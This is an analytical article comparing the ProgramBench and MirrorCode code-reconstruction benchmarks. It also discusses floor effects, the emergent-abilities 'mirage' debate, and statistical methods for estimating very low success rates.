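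By the full release, models had rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. This count is easier to raise than a solve rate because one success in any language is enough. Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 466* that the hardest programs remained unsolved. A model worked on one of the largest for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would now stop a run like that.

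Memorization may have contributed to some of these successes, since the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed to rebuild some with them, so memorization isn't the main explanation for the results.

### What explains the gap

The table shows how the two benchmarks differ.

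| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Visible tests | None | 66% on average |
| What a test checks | Often only part of the output | The exact text printed |
| Choice of programs | Nearly any suitable project | Programs judged feasible to rebuild |
| Language | Model's choice | Fixed |
| Limits | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 7 days and 10 billion tokens on the leaderboard |
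| Opus 4.7 solve rate | 0% | 56.0% |

The gap can't come mainly from a difference between models, because Opus 4.7 attempted both benchmarks. ProgramBench is also easier in two ways, since the model chooses its language and the tests are often less exact. Memorization doesn't explain the gap either, because both benchmarks use mostly public programs.

Program size explains little of the difference. Opus 4.7 came within one test of rebuilding gotree, which is almost twice as long as the median ProgramBench program, but it failed all 28 of the ProgramBench tasks that the researchers classed as easy, including one with only 212 lines of code. ProgramBench does contain some enormous programs, and the average share of tests passed falls as the programs get larger and more complex.

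The choice of programs matters more. Yang and colleagues note that the first version of MirrorCode used four programs that its creators had checked by hand to make sure an engineer could reasonably rebuild them under similar conditions. Epoch AI describes the full set as difficult but fair. Models have perfectly rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs, which proves that those can be rebuilt, but readers have to rely on the designers' judgment for the other eight.

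Unfair tasks can't explain all of the ProgramBench zeros, though. The 38 tasks that Claude Fable 5.2 later solved were clearly possible and are probably among the easier ones. If fairness were the only difference, Opus 4.7 should have solved about 56% of them, or 21 tasks, but it solved none.

The two remaining explanations are visible tests and budget. Visible tests help in two ways. First, they show what the program is supposed to do. Suppose three tests use an undocumented command like `kfreq`. If 34% of tests are hidden at random, a model has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the three. ProgramBench gives models some of the images and other unusual files that its tests use, but not the commands.

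Second, a model can use visible tests to find and fix its mistakes. The earlier program, which passes each of 770 independent tests with probability 0.99, has about a 0.04% chance of passing them all. If 262 of those tests are hidden and the model fixes every failure on the visible ones, only the hidden tests can still fail, and the chance of passing all 770 rises to about 7%.

The benefit is larger if tests fail in groups. If 19 tests check the same behaviour, at least one is almost certainly visible, and its failure shows that the behaviour doesn't work. The remaining failures are rare edge cases that only one or two hidden tests check.

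Outside these two benchmarks, an experiment on the 522 Python packages gives direct evidence that feedback from tests helps. GPT-5.6-terra scored zero on fewer packages when it could revise its code after seeing test results. But the same tests were used for feedback and grading, so the experiment doesn't show how well the gains carry over to hidden tests.

Opus 4.7 also spent far less on ProgramBench, averaging $3.81 per task compared with $251 on gotree. But ProgramBench had no spending limit, and few runs reached the time limit. Yang and colleagues found that runs with more steps or higher costs scored only slightly better.

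A larger budget could still help despite these two observations. An agent without visible tests may stop early because its own checks pass and it doesn't know that anything is wrong. The weak link between cost and score is hard to interpret, since harder programs may take more steps and still score lower. In the cmatrix runs, where the task and model stayed the same, the more expensive attempts succeeded.

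Visible tests are therefore probably the largest cause of the gap, and they make a large budget more useful by showing the model which failures to fix. This is an inference from two benchmarks that differ in several ways. A better check would be to rerun ProgramBench with two-thirds of each suite visible, first under the original limits and then with a much larger budget.

That change would also alter what ProgramBench measures. Yang and colleagues want a model to decide for itself what to try, much as a developer has to ask a product manager the right questions. At launch, Opus 4.7 spent 22.6% of its turns running or inspecting the original program, and GPT 5.4 typically finished its attempt in about ten steps. A model can score zero on ProgramBench because it never tried an option that it could easily have coded. MirrorCode's visible tests would usually have revealed the option.

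## What a zero says about a model and about progress

A model that fails all 200 ProgramBench tasks may still have a small chance of solving one. Its score of zero therefore has a margin of error, which is easy to calculate.

### The highest success rate that fits a zero

Suppose that a model solves each task with probability p, independently of the others. It then fails all 200 with probability (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>, which shrinks as p grows. It reaches 5% when

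$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.0149$$

If the true rate were above 1.49%, or about three tasks in 200, the model would score zero less than 5% of the time. This makes 1.49% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. For n tasks the bound is close to 3/n, so a zero on 48 tasks, the size of SWE-EVO, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The bound still holds for a model's average chance of passing a task when some of the 200 tasks are harder than others. If that average is p, the model fails every task with probability at most (1 − p)<sup>200</sup>. The bound applies to other programs only if the 200 are a random sample of them. ProgramBench's programs all come from open-source projects with at least 202 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, so they aren't a random sample of software in general.

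The bound is also much weaker for any single task, since one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%. The bound limits how often the model passes the tests, which can differ from how often it writes a correct program. If the tests rejected half of all correct programs, a model with a pass rate of 1.5% could be writing a correct program 3% of the time.

### Ties at the bottom

A test has a *floor effect* when it is so hard that very different candidates all get the lowest score. The nine models in the ProgramBench paper tied at zero, although GPT-5 mini passed 15.9% of the tests on average and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52.0%. The strict score can't rank these models, and it can't show improvement until one of them solves a task. If a model's true success rate rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, it would still have an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 tasks.

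A zero can't fall either, which makes the strict score useless for many experiments. Yang and colleagues repeated their evaluation but barred models from using the original program's language. They expected lower scores, because the rule should make it harder to reproduce memorized code. On the softer measure, the two Opus models did get noticeably worse, which the strict score could not have shown. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The rule may have led those models to use a language they handle better, since the share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51%.

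### Steady progress that looks like a jump

A strict score can also stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the models improve at a steady pace. Take the earlier example of programs with 40 independent behaviours, and suppose that each new model halves the share of behaviours that fail:

| Model | Behaviours that fail | Strict score | Expected tasks solved out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
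| 1 | 40% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 5% | 13% | 26 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 36% | 73 |
| 6 | 1.25% | 60% | 121 |

Models 2 and 5 each have half as many faults as their predecessors, but model 2 gets the same benchmark score as model 1, while model 5 solves 47 more tasks than the model before it.

The average pass fraction distorts progress in the opposite way. It rises by 20 percentage points from model 1 to model 2 but by only 1.25 points from model 5 to model 6, so later progress seems to have stalled. Neither curve shows the true speed of progress. Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, which spreads the rise over more models than in this table.

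### Are sudden jumps in ability a mirage?

This effect is central to a dispute about language models in general. In a 2022 position paper, Jason Wei and co-authors defined *emergent abilities* as abilities that small models lack and large models have. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose steeply at a size nobody had predicted.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability s, and an answer counts only if all five digits are right. By the same product rule that applies to test suites, the score is about s<sup>5</sup>, so it rises from 3% to 59% as s goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected number of wrong digits falls in a straight line over the same range, from 2.5 to 0.5.

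The researchers checked the idea on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, scores jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the edits needed to correct the same answers. When they added more test questions, every model's accuracy was above chance, even that of the small models that had seemed unable to do the task. Part of the apparent jump had come from test sets too small to detect rare successes.

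Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Only four of its 39 preferred metrics showed a jump in hand-labelled data, and two of these accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since more jumps will appear under a widely used metric anyway.

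The researchers could test LaMDA, a family of Google models, more directly because its outputs were public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network's error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly as the network grew, but the number of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off jumped.

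Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that real jumps are impossible, and they acknowledged that the best metric may depend on what people want. Wei took up this point in a reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, with the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and of little help. Wei also shows tasks on which even the softer measures bend sharply, including writing words in a phonetic alphabet.

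Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the models to an athlete in training whose jump height grows gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Barak accepts the explanation but not the word "mirage", because many real tasks consist of steps that must all succeed. People often can't break such a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it.

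Schaeffer and colleagues show that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. Wei and Barak reply that whole, correct answers can still arrive suddenly, and that this is what matters to users. The two sides mostly answer different questions, so both can be right about ProgramBench. But Wei's example of 15 + 23 fits programs less well, because 37 is a useless answer to that sum, while a program that lacks one feature may still be useful.

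Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting point. It scored each model on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in the answer, and the scores still fell into separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, such as the length of the words a model writes.

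The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all. None of the three follow-up studies examined whole programs, so they don't show how much of a sudden rise on a coding benchmark comes from the grading rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking this by replacing the exact-match score with a continuous one and looking at easy and hard tasks separately.

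Some jumps in performance are unrelated to a model's size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A zero therefore reflects the prompt, tools and settings as well as the model. For example, GPT-5.5 scored zero on the cmatrix task at its default effort setting but solved it at a higher one.

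### What it costs to measure a 0.1% success rate

The most direct way to detect a success rate too low to show up in the score is to make more attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a task, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which reaches 95% at 2,995 attempts. But a single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. In 10,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the estimate has a standard error of about 32% of its value. Reducing that to 10% takes 100,000 attempts.

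The table multiplies these numbers by the average cost of one attempt in the ProgramBench paper:

| Goal | Attempts | GPT-5 mini ($0.03) | Claude Opus 4.7 ($3.81) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($27.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one success | 2,995 | $90 | $11,400 | $81,100 |
| Standard error of 32% | 10,000 | $300 | $38,100 | $270,900 |
| Standard error of 10% | 100,000 | $3,000 | $381,000 | $2.7 million |

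These amounts are for one task. For all 200, the middle row would come to $7.6 million with Opus 4.7. Estimating the average over the benchmark is much cheaper, because the attempts can be spread across tasks. With 50 attempts at each task, 10,000 in total, a researcher could estimate an average success rate of 0.1% at least as precisely as the middle row allows for one task. But 50 attempts per task wouldn't reliably show which tasks the model can sometimes solve.

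A fixed number of attempts wastes money on easy tasks and may be too small for hard ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore generates attempts until r of them have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. The researchers call this method PassUntil, set r to 1 or 2, and usually stop at 100,000 attempts if the model hasn't succeeded by then.

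The formula r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed result most probable, but it's too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, it averages about 0.69%, because an early lucky pass produces a very large estimate. When r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the success rate of the largest:

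| Task and training data | Predicted | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and other text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% in the paper's abstract is the best of the four results, but the table shows that success rates well below 1% can be predictable. Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji, was a standard example of an emergent ability.

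PassUntil can't measure success rates below a certain level. On three of eight further tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose increasingly fast as the models grew, so the usual curve didn't fit. PassUntil also requires tasks that a random guess can't pass, which excludes multiple-choice questions and any programming task whose tests accept a dummy program.

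### The logarithm of the pass rate

An average success rate hardly changes when the rate on one hard problem rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, but the natural logarithm of that problem's rate rises by 2.3. Logarithms also turn the product in the strict score into a sum. For the last five models in the table of steady progress, the negative logarithms of the strict scores are 8.9, 4.2, 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5. They roughly halve each time, as the faults do, so the jump in the strict scores disappears on this scale.

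OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the curve

$$-\,\text{mean of }\log(\text{pass rate})=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

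But the six groups leave out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem with no successes would make the whole average minus infinity. OpenAI fitted the curve only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of samples, and it calls very low pass rates "difficult or impossible to estimate". The forecast therefore works only for pass rates at least slightly above zero.

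The mean logarithm also differs from the score most people want, the average success rate. If a model solves one problem every time and another once in 10,000 attempts, its average success rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1%.

For whole programs, a straight extrapolation may be too optimistic. Hu and colleagues prove that if a task has several steps, and each step improves along its own curve of this form, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the curve. The easy steps produce the early gains, and later progress depends on the hardest step. Progress on a program would follow this pattern if models improved quickly on 39 of its 40 behaviours and slowly on the other.

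### Using the results of other tasks

When no single task gives enough information, a statistical model can combine many tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that 100 samples per task are too few to measure a success rate below 1/100 on any one task, but researchers can still count how many tasks fall into that range. They fit a curve to the distribution of success rates across all tasks and use it to estimate the part where the rates are too small to observe.

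In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) improve on this by fitting the curve directly to the number of successes on each task and giving the hardest tasks more of the attempts. Their predictions came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

Both methods need some successes to be useful, because if every attempt at every task failed, the best-fitting curve would put all the success rates at zero. One attempt per task, as in ProgramBench, is enough to estimate the average success rate but not how the rate varies between tasks. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every task has some chance of success and that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. The first assumption may fail if a task has an unfair test, and the second fails if an agent learns from its last failure.

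Item response models, the family used for exam answers, run into the same problem. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty z, and sets

$$\text{probability of solving the task}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}$$

The formula accounts for task difficulty, so it can compare models that attempted different tasks. But if a model fails every task, the best estimate of its ability is minus infinity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench* page, which fits a version of this formula to 192 systems and 89 tasks, reports that 22 of the systems had the same result on every task, so their abilities have no finite estimate. All nine models in the ProgramBench paper would have an estimated ability of minus infinity.

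Researchers could treat each test, instead of each task, as one exam question. Nearly all programs pass some tests, so the estimated abilities would be finite. But because many tests fail together, the estimates would look more precise than they are.

Reporting the full distribution of pass fractions takes less work than any of these methods, because the grader has already run the tests. The top of the distribution is more useful than the average for predicting strict scores. A model with many programs that pass 99% of their tests is probably closer to solving tasks than one whose programs all pass 60%. How close it is depends on whether the remaining failures come from a few small oversights or from tests that no reasonable program would pass.

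### Does a softer score predict later strict scores?

In reply to the mirage argument, Wei wrote that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but that there was no substantial evidence for this yet. The best evidence since then on coding tasks comes from *DataDecide* by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), who trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, up to one billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, they tested whether small models could predict which one would produce the better billion-parameter model.

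On HumanEval and MBPP, the small models solved so few problems that their strict scores were almost useless as predictors. The researchers then used the probability that each small model gave to the correct answer, which predicted the winner by strict score in about 80% of pairs of collections. This softer score worked because it differed between collections by more than it varied randomly between training runs.

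On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change made almost no difference. The researchers could predict large models' results there from small models only when they also scored the large models by the probability of the correct answer. In that case one soft score predicts another, which doesn't answer Wei's question.

Even the 80% result concerns only the order of two models, not how high they will score or when they will rise above zero. The largest models tested were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were single short functions. The softer score was a probability rather than a pass fraction, and outsiders often can't obtain such probabilities for commercial models.

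No published study appears to have tested whether pass fractions on whole programs predict later strict scores. The data to do so exist. The Stanford lab's page on ProgramBench lists fractional test scores for 28 systems but includes no forecast. A simple check would be to rank the 200 tasks by the May models' average pass fraction and see whether later models solved them in roughly that order.

The leaderboard results so far are mixed. Anthropic's models had the only almost resolved tasks in May, and later Claude models solved dozens, but the first model to solve a task was GPT-5.5. Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 were fairly close on almost resolved tasks but far apart on solved ones, so a forecast from the 95% threshold alone would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. Separate runs may explain part of that gap.
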